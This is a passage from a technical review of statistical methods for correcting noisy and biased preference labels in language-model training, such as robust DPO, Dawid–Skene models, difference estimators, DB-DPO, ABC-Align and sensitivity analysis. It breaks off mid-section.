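A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough. When w is one half, the label has no effect on training, and when w is 0, the model is trained on the opposite label.

One experiment tested the method on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels randomly flipped, comparing the resulting answers with those of DPO trained on the original labels. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO's win rate against those answers fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the method's went from 53.4% to 55.1%.

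Luo and colleagues' method may not have produced this result by finding the wrong labels. It down-weighted about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the correct ones, and at most half of the labels it down-weighted were wrong. PLC-DPO, a rival method that spread its corrections evenly over correct and flipped labels, had nearly the same average win rate (54.0% compared with 54.1%). Luo and colleagues' method also beat DPO without any added flips, with a win rate of 52.8%.

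Luo and colleagues simulated something closer to a systematic bias, with label flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the learned preference and the true one was 0.59 radians for ordinary DPO, 0.57 for their method and 0.15 with correct labels, so the method removed only about 6% of the excess error. Their proof that the method works assumes that ordinary DPO starts it in roughly the right direction, and they note that feature-dependent flips can make this assumption false.

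There is also a proven limit on any method that uses one label per pair. If someone knows the true scores and considers a flipped label as likely as a correct one, their best possible guess about whether the label is flipped is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^d), where d is the higher-scoring response's lead. That is 27% for a lead of 1 and 12% for a lead of 2.

### Using an AI judge to flag biased labels

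Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in outside information about which labels to distrust. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the label receives the weight

σ(k × (θ − D)).

The weight is one half when D equals θ, and k controls how sharply it falls as D rises. The weight multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a suspect label has less influence on the scores.

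The main test used questions covering 29 biases, such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. Each question came with a correct answer and a biased one, and the training labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the language model Mistral-7B gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with equal weights cut this to 1.8%, while training with the judge's weights raised it to 67.6%.

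A method that follows the majority of labels would fail here because most of them are wrong. Weighting can succeed if a biased label has less than a third of a correct label's weight. Lowering every weight by the same factor only changes the scale of the scores, and training with a fixed weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on every label worked as badly as training with a weight of 1.

The method still needs some reference labels. For each of the 29 biases, Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples (580 in total) to check whether the judge was wrong more often than right, and reversed its verdicts if it was. They also used validation pairs with known answers to choose k and θ. Twenty examples are usually enough to detect a judge that is right only 30% of the time, because it would get most of them right less than 2% of the time. But a judge that is right 45% of the time would pass the check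 about a quarter of the time.

The benefit depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases where the judge was right in more than 85% of cases, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with equal weights. For the four where it was right in less than 55%, the gain was at most one point. A judge may also share the raters' bias. The commercial AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested usually chose the sycophantic version, so they would be a poor check on sycophancy.

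### Inferring error rates from agreement

Latent-class models estimate error rates without reference labels by comparing several raters' labels on the same items. Dawid and Skene published a widely used version in 1979 for medical observers. Their method starts with a guess at each item's true class, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each rater disagrees with that guess. It then recalculates the probable true classes, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

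A small example shows where the information comes from. Suppose three raters are wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, independently and equally often in both directions. The first and second agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. For any two raters with error rates ε₁ and ε₂,

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁) × (1 − 2ε₂).

The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so we have three equations for three unknown error rates. For the first rater, (1 − 2ε₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives an error rate of 10%, the correct value.

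Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough to estimate both tests' error rates and how common a disease is, if researchers apply both tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population provides three independent proportions, and the resulting six match the number of unknowns: the disease's true share in each population and each test's sensitivity and specificity. But the method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. A developer who used code and medical advice as the two populations would be assuming that error rates don't depend on the topic.

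These models also assume that raters' mistakes are independent given the true class. Suppose a polished style makes the worse response look better in 20% of pairs. Three raters each choose the response that looks better 90% of the time. A fourth checks for flaws and chooses the response that is actually better 90% of the time. Apart from the shared effect of style, the raters' mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions.

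| | True error rate | Error rate that the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three raters swayed by polish | 26% | 10% |
| The rater who checks for flaws | 10% | 26% |

The first three raters agree with one another on 82% of pairs and with the fourth on only 69%, so the model estimates that the fourth is unreliable. It fits the labels perfectly, but its hidden class is which response looks better. If it were fitted to only the first three raters' labels, it would estimate that their unanimous labels are wrong in about 1 in 700 pairs, when they are actually wrong in 1 in 5.

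Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build on Dawid and Skene's approach but need only one label per pair, because the language model in training takes the place of the other raters. Each rater has a reliability η, the chance that one of their labels is correct. If the language model assigns probability p to the recorded preference, the label is correct with probability

p × η / [p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)].

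When a rater's reliability, η, is 90%, a label has a 90% chance of being correct if the model gives the recorded preference a 50% chance. If the model gives it only a 1% chance, the label has an 8% chance of being correct, and training mostly pushes the model towards the opposite label. The method then moves each rater's reliability towards the average of these probabilities of being correct and repeats the process.

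Cao and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people, without deliberately flipping any labels. With Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 41.1%, compared with 36.7% for DPO. With Mistral-7B, it was 31.8%, compared with 28.8% for DPO. Because there were no reference labels, these results don't show whether the raters who lost influence were careless or had unusual tastes.

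RE-PO treated all the UltraFeedback labels as one rater's work because the data did not identify raters. With only one rater, RE-PO is another correction with a single flip rate, except that it estimates the rate during training. Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% when η started at 90%, but only to about 31% with the three other starting values tested.

Shared bias remains a problem because a language model that has learned to favour polished answers will reduce the influence of the rater who checks for flaws. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones, but only if the model's preferences are already correct. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. A single reliability estimate per rater also can't describe someone who is right 95% of the time when the longer response is better but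 60% of the time when the shorter one is better.

### When the experimenter chooses the error

Experiments with injected errors can show that a correction works when its assumption about the errors holds, but not whether real raters make that kind of error. The type of error injected can also matter a lot. Robust DPO assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped. When Wang and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF at random, robust DPO had a win rate of 84.4% with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 69.8% for ordinary DPO. When Xu and colleagues used their feature-based rule to reverse 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, robust DPO's win rate was 57.8%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary DPO. The type of error may not be the only reason for the different results, because the models and data also differed and robust DPO beat ordinary DPO on Xu and colleagues' other dataset.

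Most of the errors researchers injected into language-model training data also had no consistent direction. Random flips do not favour any feature, and the rule Xu and colleagues used ignores which response is longer. Horter and colleagues did push labels in a consistent direction, but they knew which biases to look for and which answer was correct.

Experiments that inject label errors usually treat the original labels as correct. If raters had already favoured long answers in both the training and the test data, a method that removed this bias would lose accuracy on the test. The researchers also compared the finished models' answers, which avoids the test labels, but they used AI judges, which can favour long answers too.

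In a harder test, researchers would reverse 35% of the labels that favour shorter answers, but only on requests for advice, and would not tell the people designing the correction about the change. This would show whether a method can find a directional error that depends on context. Measuring how often real raters make such errors would require reference labels.

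## Training experiments with a validation subsample

A developer who has reference labels for some of the pairs can correct the training loss directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Survey statisticians have corrected averages this way since the 1970s, and several papers from 2026 apply the idea to preference training.

### The difference estimator

The correction takes three steps:

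1. Compute the average loss over all pairs, using the recorded labels.
2. In the validation subsample, compute the average loss with the recorded labels and again with the reference labels, and take the difference.
3. Subtract that difference from the loss in step 1.

The same steps can correct a share. Suppose raters chose the longer response in 65% of a large set of advice pairs, and experts review a random 200 of the pairs. In these 200, the raters chose the longer response 136 times and the experts chose it 106 times, so the raters' share is 15 points too high. Subtracting 15 points from 65% gives a corrected share of 50%.

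The experts' labels alone would have given 53%, because the random draw included too many pairs with a good long response. This excess also shows up in the raters' labels, which favour the longer response in 68% of the sample but only 65% of the full set. Taking the difference between the experts' and raters' labels on the sample cancels the excess.

This calculation needs no model of the error, because the experts' reviews measure the net effect of any bias or carelessness among the raters. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) stresses that the estimate is unbiased however bad the cheap labels are, as long as the reviewed items are a random sample. The quality of the cheap labels affects only the precision. With the error rates from the earlier advice example (95% sensitivity and 65% specificity), the standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the experts' labels alone.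 The 200 reviews then give about the same precision as 280 expert reviews would on their own.

Very poor labels make the estimate less precise than the reviews alone. If the raters had chosen their labels by coin toss, subtracting those labels would have doubled the variance. A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the cheap labels' contribution by a weight, which is close to zero when the labels carry little information. In the advice example the best weight is 0.66, and the 200 reviews combined with the cheap labels give about the same precision as 330 reviews alone.

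Mozer shows that the basic version is identical to an estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and that machine-learning researchers reintroduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that survey statisticians mostly estimated means and totals, while the newer work also covers regression coefficients and other fitted parameters. Training a reward model also involves fitting parameters.

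### What the correction does to a reward model

If d is the first response's score minus the second's, the Bradley–Terry loss for the label "first" minus the loss for the label "second" is −d. A reviewed pair contributes nothing to the correction if the rater and the expert agree. If the rater chose the longer response and the expert chose the shorter one, the correction adds the longer response's score minus the shorter one's to the loss, and training reduces that difference.

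Each disagreement affects the scores for its own prompt, so the correction can differ between contexts. Mozer shows that a single pooled correction, which is the same in every context, gives wrong comparisons between groups. In the earlier example of factual and advice pairs, subtracting the average excess of 7.5 points from both shares would leave the false 15-point gap between them, no matter how many pairs the experts review.

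In the training loss, by contrast, disagreements on factual pairs go in both directions and cancel out, while those on advice pairs mostly lower the scores of long advice. A reward model that can distinguish the topics will, on average, learn the right preference for each. If the experts reviewed only a few pairs on a topic, the correction for that topic will be noisy.

Like the loss for known error rates, the corrected loss can fall without limit if a network memorises the reviewed pairs. Those pairs are also heavily weighted. With 200 reviews for 10,000 pairs, one disagreement counts as much as 50 ordinary labels.

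### Why the sampling probabilities must be known

Experts need not review every kind of pair at the same rate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a version for unequal rates, called design-based supervised learning. It first trains a model to predict the reference label from the cheap label and other features. An item that nobody reviewed gets this prediction as its label. A reviewed item gets

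prediction + (reference label − prediction) / (chance of review).

Suppose the model gives a 0.7 probability that the longer response is better, the experts would choose the shorter one (a reference label of 0), and the pair has a 10% chance of review. The corrected label is 0.7 − 0.7/0.1, or −6.3, if the experts review the pair, and 0.7 if they don't. The average over the two possibilities is 0.1 × (−6.3) + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0, which equals the reference label and would be the same for any other prediction.

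However, the developer must use the correct chance of review. If the developer assumed it was 20%, the corrected label for a reviewed pair would be −2.8 and the average would be 0.35, so half of the error would remain. The chance must also be above zero for every item, because weighting cannot correct the labels for a kind of pair that experts never see.

A preference loss can use a label of −6.3, odd as it looks, because the loss can be written as −log σ(−d) − (label × d). This is linear in the label, so a label that is correct on average gives a loss that is correct on average.

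Egami and colleagues tested the method on text classification. In one task, a language model identified misinformation in 500 texts with 78% accuracy. Estimates of the share of misinformation based on its labels alone were off by about nine percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true share in fewer than 1% of simulations. Combining the model's labels with 100 expert labels removed the bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model's accuracy was only 57%, the typical error was 4.9 points with the combined labels and 5.0 with the expert labels alone.

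Other studies disagree about how much the cheap labels help. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) found that corrected model labels often gave more precise estimates than the validation data alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 social science hypotheses and found that human labels alone often gave the best protection against false positives. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also controlled false positives, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. An experiment on corrected training therefore needs a comparison with a model trained on the reference labels alone.

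### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the difference estimator to DPO. Their method, DB-DPO, minimises

The corrected loss is the average DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs, minus the average over the reference pairs of w × [loss with the AI label − loss with the reference label].

The weight w accounts for the different sources of the two sets of pairs. The reference pairs came from existing datasets, while a language model wrote the responses in the AI-labelled pairs. For each response, Xia and colleagues estimated how many times more likely it was to come from the language model than from the dataset, then multiplied the estimates for the two responses in a pair to get w. If both responses are twice as likely to come from the language model, w is 4.

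They estimated these ratios with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. To limit the influence of any one pair, they clipped each weight w to between 0.8 and 1.25, so a weight of 4 became 1.25, although their theory assumes unclipped weights. The weights made little difference on the summarization task, where the win rate was 74.6% with them and 74.0% without.

The theory also indicates how many reference labels are needed. One term in the error bound depends on the AI judge's disagreement rate divided by the number of reference labels, because only disagreements contribute to the correction. A judge that disagrees half as often therefore needs about half as many reference labels.

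The experiments used AI judges with deliberately added biases.

| Task | Rule added to the AI judge | Agreement with reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a film review positively | Choose the first-listed review when the two seem similarly positive | 63.0% |
| Summarise a forum post | Choose the longer summary if the lengths differ by more than 4.5 words | 63.1% |
| Reply to a chatbot user | Choose the reply that the judge's own model finds much more probable | 67.1% |

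The rules for summaries and replies create a bias towards a feature of the response. The rule for reviews mostly adds random error, because both reviews in an AI-labelled pair are independent samples from the same model and their order is unrelated to their content.

A sentiment classifier supplied the reference labels for the film reviews. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks in place of human raters, even though the source datasets for both tasks contain human choices. By default, 20% of the training pairs had reference labels.

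The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a fixed alternative, which was the starting model's text for reviews and a response from the dataset for the other tasks. "Mixed labels" means ordinary DPO on the reference and AI labels together.

| Task and final judge | Mixed labels | DB-DPO | Reference labels on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
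| Summaries, Claude Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot replies, Claude Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Chatbot replies, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

DB-DPO beat mixed labels in every row. On summaries judged by Haiku, it recovered a little over a quarter of the loss caused by the biased labels. Haiku also supplied the reference labels for that task, so its judgments measure how well the model learned Haiku's preferences. Gains were smaller when judged by GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training. On chatbot replies, the gain under Luna was 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error of either win rate, about 1.9 points.

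*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to image generation, combining a small set of human labels with a larger set from a biased AI judge.

### DIPO and the number of reference labels

Xia and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains a model to maximise the probability that people prefer its responses to the starting model's, minus a drift penalty. In the debiased version, DIPO, the model writes new responses at every step and the AI judge compares them with the starting model's responses. DIPO then subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias, measured on the reference pairs and weighted towards responses the current model is likely to write.

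A variant called DIPO+ adds a second estimate of the win probability, based on the reference labels alone. Its summaries had a win rate of 75.8% with Haiku as the judge, compared with 69.8% for DIPO and 65.6% for ordinary IPO on mixed labels. However, the extra term doubles the weight on winning without changing the drift penalty. Xia and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to halving the penalty, so part of the improvement may come from stronger training.

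They then varied the share of the 14,764 summarization pairs that had reference labels.

| Method and final judge | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-label DPO, Haiku | 67.1% | 67.9% | 71.8% | 72.5% |
| DB-DPO, Haiku | 69.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 76.3% |
| DIPO, Haiku | 69.0% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 68.2% |
| DIPO+, Haiku | 72.0% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Mixed-label DPO, GPT | 69.5% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
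| DB-DPO, GPT | 69.9% | 72.5% | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| DIPO, GPT | 68.2% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| DIPO+, GPT | 71.6% | 72.3% | 72.2% | 71.9% |

DB-DPO with 10% reference labels did about as well as mixed-label DPO with 30%, so the correction helped roughly as much as tripling the expert work. With 5% reference labels, DB-DPO's advantage under GPT was only 0.4 points.

DIPO got worse under GPT as reference labels increased, falling to 63.5% with 30% reference labels, compared with 68.8% for ordinary IPO on the same labels. The margins of error are about 1.2 points, but they reflect only the choice of test prompts for a single trained model. Retraining with a different random seed could shift the results by more. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether the extra labels hurt DIPO or the run went badly by chance.

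### The missing baseline

Xia and colleagues compared their methods with training on mixed labels and with training on reference labels for every pair. They did not train a model on only the reference labels available to DB-DPO, which would have been about 2,950 summarization pairs at 20%. The results therefore show that correcting the AI labels is better than using them uncorrected, but not that it is better than discarding them and training on the reference labels alone.

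This matters because the AI labels were so poor. Suppose the aim were to estimate a share near 50%, and the judge erred equally often in both directions. The basic difference estimator would then be more precise than an estimate from the reference labels alone only if the two sets of labels agreed on over 75% of pairs. With 63% agreement, its variance would be almost 50% higher than that of the reference-only estimate. Even with the best weight, adding the AI labels would improve precision only as much as collecting about 7% more reference labels.

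The same threshold applies to the noise in the gradient at the start of training, when the model has no preference between the responses. Errors that mostly go in one direction are easier to correct, so the length bias in the summarization test may have done less harm than the threshold suggests. The AI-labelled pairs also cover many more posts than the reference labels do. Still, a model trained on the reference labels alone could plausibly have matched DB-DPO.

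### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did include that baseline. The noise in any unbiased correction depends on the number of reference labels, and adding more cheap labels can't reduce it below a certain level. ABC-Align reduces the noise further by leaving some of the bias in place.

At each training step, it combines three gradients:

a × (reference labels, reviewed pairs) + b × (cheap labels, other pairs) + (1 − a − b) × (cheap labels, reviewed pairs).

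Setting both a and b to 1 gives the difference estimator. With a at 1 and b at 0, training uses only reference labels, and with a at 0 and b at 1, it uses only cheap labels on the unreviewed pairs. The update retains a share 1 − a of the cheap labels' bias, regardless of b.

If cheap labels are unlimited, the value of a that minimises the expected squared error is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias in the gradient, n is the number of reviewed pairs in the step, and S is the part of the reference gradient's variance that the cheap labels can't explain. If B² equals S/n, a is one half and the squared error is half that of the best unbiased correction. ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training. It splits each batch of reviewed pairs in half to help distinguish bias from noise, since a bias recurs in both halves.

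Minimising the error of each step can leave too much bias over a whole training run. Suppose a step uses 16 reviewed pairs and B² equals S/400. Then a is about 0.04, so about 96% of the bias stays in the update. Over thousands of steps, the noise partly averages out, while the bias keeps pushing in the same direction. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias persists and describe a variant that gradually removes it.

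### ABC-Align with 1% to 10% reference labels

In the main experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained the final scoring layer of a reward model on the Skywork preference data. They kept the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs as reference labels and randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels on the rest. ABC-Align had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs in all nine settings. With 1% reference labels and 20% flips, it reached 77%. PP-SSL, an earlier method that keeps a at 1, reached 70%, and training on the reference labels alone reached 64%.

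Random flips do little harm to accuracy, as in Wu's experiments, so they make leaving the bias in place look safer than it is. Frankel and colleagues tried fixed settings of a and b that add up to 1, and accuracy peaked with a at about 0.2. A bias that reverses the order of long and short responses would need more correction.

They therefore also took cheap labels from weaker reward models, which disagreed with the original labels mainly over style, such as verbosity and formatting. In this test, 5% of the pairs had reference labels.

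| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with original labels | Reference labels only | Mixed labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, the labels come from an untrained scoring layer, which agrees with the original labels no more often than chance, so they should add no useful information about preferences. PP-SSL accordingly did no better than training on the reference labels alone, but ABC-Align gained five points, possibly because mixing in gradients from these labels keeps the model from overfitting a small set of reference labels. If so, part of the gain in the other rows may also come from reduced overfitting and have little to do with correcting bias. ABC-Align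 also did better with the second source than with the more accurate first one, which suggests that differences of a couple of points may be noise.

Accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs is also a weak test of style bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the original labels favour list-like structure. If some of that preference is a bias, the reference labels in this experiment contain it too. A more direct test would compare the reward models' scores for responses that differ only in length or formatting.

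ABC-Align also performed best when Frankel and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on UltraFeedback. With 10% random flips and 5% reference labels, it reached 72% accuracy, compared with 69% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the reference labels alone.

### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the reference labels as correct, so they leave in place any error that the experts share with the raters.

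Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, deal with a common case in which ordinary reviewers check a sample and an expert settles only some of their labels. Their method corrects twice. It uses the expert's decisions to correct the reviewers' labels, and the corrected reviews to correct the cheap labels. For each item, the corrected label is the sum of

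- a prediction from the cheap label and other known features,
- if reviewers checked the item, (prediction that also uses the reviewers' labels − first prediction) / (chance of review),
- if the expert also checked it, (expert's label − second prediction) / (chance of both checks).

If reviewers check a random 1,000 of 10,000 pairs and an expert checks a random 250 of those, each expert decision represents 40 pairs. The other 750 reviews still help to the extent that they predict what the expert would have decided.

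In simulations with 50,000 items, the true regression coefficient was 1. Treating the reviewers' majority label as the truth gave estimates that were far too low, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. Taking a majority didn't help because the reviewers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. The double correction removed nearly all the bias, and its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

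Using the expert's labels alone also removed the bias but was less precise. The typical error was 21% larger than the double correction's when the reviewers and cheap labels were good, 11% larger in a more realistic case, and 1% larger when both were poor. On Wikipedia comments, where labels from a separate group of crowdworkers served as the truth, the error was 18% larger.

Chew and Williams applied their method to regressions, not reward models. Their corrected labels should also work for reward models, because the preference loss is linear in the label. However, the method treats the expert's decisions as correct, so any bias in them carries over into the corrected labels.

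### Choosing which pairs to review

A random sample of pairs includes few examples of rare kinds of prompt. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 pairs, of which 1,000 concern medical advice, and experts can review 1,000. A random sample would include about 50 medical pairs. If raters make mistakes on these as often as in the advice example, the estimated excess of long responses would have a standard error of six points. Reviewing 300 medical pairs and 700 others would reduce this to 2.4 points, while increasing the standard error for the other topics by only about 16%. As in health research, the developer must then weight each reviewed pair by the number it represents, about 3 for medical pairs and 27 for the rest.

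The recorded label can also show where errors are likely. In the advice example, 27% of the labels favoring the longer response are wrong, compared with 7% of those favoring the shorter one. The most efficient way to split 200 reviews is to check 152 labels from the first group and 48 from the second. This lowers the standard error for advice as a whole from 3.0 points to 2.7 without adding reviews.

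Close pairs are worth extra reviews because raters tend to disagree on them more often. To find them, a developer could look for pairs where raters disagreed, where the rater chose "slightly better", or where the reward model's scores are nearly equal. In the settings that Chew and Williams studied, it worked well to review 10–20% of items and have an expert settle 10–25% of the reviewed items, starting with those on which the reviewers disagreed.

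They insist that the expert also review some items on which raters agreed. A bias that raters share produces wrong labels that nobody disputes, and a biased reward model can score a long answer far above a short one with no sign that the pair is close. Suppose raters agree on 8,000 pairs and are wrong on 3% of them. If the expert reviewed only disputed pairs, all 240 mistakes would be missed. Reviewing 2% of the undisputed pairs would find about five, and each would count as 50 pairs in the correction. An estimate based on five mistakes is rough, but it would show that undisputed labels can be wrong.

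### Renewing the subsample during training

A subsample can become outdated because training changes the responses the model writes. Egami and colleagues note that their method doesn't cover cases where the target documents are unavailable when the experts label. Reinforcement learning creates this problem, since the responses the reward model scores later in training don't exist when the experts label the first pairs.

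Weights like those in DB-DPO can correct for small changes in the model, but they make the estimate less precise. Suppose that after some training, 190 of 200 reviewed pairs are less typical of the model and get a weight of 0.5, while the other 10 get a weight of 10. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 36 equally weighted pairs. Clipping the large weights restores precision but moves the correction back towards the old responses. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a wider clipping range of about 0.7 to 1.43 gave slightly lower win rates than the default for both DIPO and DIPO+.

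Weighting the old pairs can't help with a kind of response they don't contain. If a model starts to flatter users in a new way, experts have to judge new examples before anyone can estimate how the raters or the AI judge respond to them.

Frankel and colleagues demonstrate continual renewal in an experiment on school mathematics. At every step the model wrote new solutions, a program checked the answers in some of them, and ABC-Align recalculated a and b from the results. With reference scores on 5% of the prompts, the trained model solved 72.1% of the test problems, about two percentage points more than with PP-SSL. Checking answers at every step is easy for a program, but not for experts reviewing medical advice.

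For advice tasks, the developer could instead pause after each round of training, sample new response pairs from the current model with known selection probabilities, and have experts label them. The developer should keep some of these pairs out of training. A model can fit the reference labels used to correct its loss, so only labels not used in training can show whether the bias is gone.

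## Bias analysis when reference labels are scarce

A developer with few or no reference labels can still work out how wrong the recorded labels would have to be to change a conclusion. Epidemiologists call this quantitative bias analysis. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues, 2024) recommends it because researchers usually just mention a possible bias as a limitation, and subjective guesses about its effect are prone to error. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of systematic reviews in nutrition. About 60% of the reviews considered misclassified diets, but only 13% discussed the direction or likely size of the bias.

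The simplest analysis assumes one value for sensitivity and one for specificity. A fuller analysis uses a grid of values, and the most elaborate draws thousands of values at random from a plausible range.

### One assumed pair of error rates

Suppose raters preferred the longer response in 620 of 1,000 pairs, and no expert has checked any of them. If sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 71%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true share of

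(0.62 + 0.71 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.71 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.66 = 50%.

The apparent preference for longer responses would therefore disappear if raters wrongly chose the longer response in 29% of the pairs where the shorter one is better.

A reward model learns log-odds, so the developer also needs the corrected odds. Dividing the corrected share for the longer response by the corrected share for the shorter one cancels the denominators, which leaves

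reward difference = log[(recorded share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity − recorded share)].

A reward model given only which of two responses is longer would learn a reward difference of 0.49 between them from the recorded labels and 0 from the corrected labels.

The formula also gives the other error rates that would remove the preference. The reward difference is zero whenever sensitivity minus specificity equals twice the recorded share minus one, which is 24 percentage points here. A sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of 71% satisfies this condition, as does 85% with 61%. The developer can judge whether a 24-point gap is believable without knowing either rate exactly.

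### A grid for each context

The answer from a single assumed pair can look more certain than it is. A grid shows how much the answer depends on the assumption. This grid gives the true share for the longer response when the recorded share is 62%.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 75% | Sensitivity 85% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 49% | 40% |
| 70% | 71% | 58% | 49% |
| 80% | 76% | 65% | 56% |
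| 90% | 80% | 69% | 61% |

A developer who is willing to assume only minimum values for sensitivity and specificity can use the extremes of the allowed ranges to calculate bounds on the true share, an alternative that Brown and colleagues also describe. If sensitivity is at least 85% and specificity is at least 80%, the true share lies between 52.5% and 73%. People would then prefer longer responses at least slightly, whatever the exact rates within those ranges.

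The pooled grid can hide differences between contexts. Suppose the longer response won in 270 of the 500 pairs that answer factual questions and in 350 of the 500 that answer requests for advice. The next grid keeps sensitivity at 95% and adds the reward difference that a model using only topic and length would learn.

| Specificity | Factual: true share | Factual: reward difference | Advice: true share | Advice: reward difference |
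|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 52% | 0.07 | 71% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 45% | −0.19 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 37% | −0.54 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 25% | −1.07 | 55% | 0.18 |

The developer can use a different row for each context. If raters judge facts well but length often misleads them about advice, the developer might assume a specificity of 90% for factual questions and 60% for advice. The corrected reward differences would then be 0.07 and 0.18, so most of the apparent difference between the topics would come from rater error. With a drift penalty β of 0.25, ideal training on the recorded labels would multiply the odds of long advice by about 30, while training with the corrected reward difference would only double them.

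### Error rates that do not fit the data

Some assumed values of sensitivity and specificity produce impossible results. If sensitivity on advice were 65% and specificity 90%, the formula would give 545 pairs out of 500 in which the longer response deserved to win, so at least one of the rates is probably wrong.

Ghoreishi and colleagues had to deal with negative counts in their study of vegetarians. They compared how 11,180 American adults described their diet with what they remembered eating on one or two days. The error is in the exposure rather than the outcome, but the arithmetic is the same. Only 2.2% called themselves vegetarian, and 68% of those reported eating meat, poultry or fish. Measured against these recalls, self-description had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%.

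When so few people report a diet, a tiny change in specificity can make the corrected count negative. For example, 115 of the 5,747 participants with normal bone density called themselves vegetarian. With 32% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity, the corrected count is 94. It falls to zero if specificity is 98%, and to −19 if specificity is 97.9%, because false reports alone would then exceed the 115 observed.

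Predictive values can't produce negative counts because they give each person a probability of being vegetarian, and a sum of probabilities can't be negative. Ghoreishi and colleagues could use them because they had food records for all the participants. Predictive values borrowed from another population could be just as wrong as a borrowed specificity, but there would be no negative count to reveal the error.

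The study also shows how much the assumption of nondifferential error matters. The table gives odds ratios for low bone density in vegetarians compared with non-vegetarians, adjusted for other characteristics.

| Measure of diet | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description, uncorrected | 1.11 | 0.76–1.63 |
| Food records | 1.27 | 0.80–2.01 |
| Corrected, same error rates with and without low bone density | 2.16 | 1.06–4.94 |
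| Corrected, separate error rates | 1.33 | 0.45–3.54 |
| Corrected, separate predictive values | 1.33 | 0.64–2.65 |

The correction that assumes the same error rates for everyone is the only one whose interval excludes 1, and its estimate is the furthest from the result based on food records. A reader who saw only that analysis might conclude that vegetarians are at higher risk.

The food records are an imperfect reference. Sensitivity was low because about 175 people reported eating no meat, poultry or fish but did not call themselves vegetarian. Many of them may have eaten none only on the days recorded.

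### Drawing error rates at random

A grid treats every cell alike, even if some are much more plausible than others. Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* describes a version that draws error rates from chosen distributions. For preference data, the steps are:

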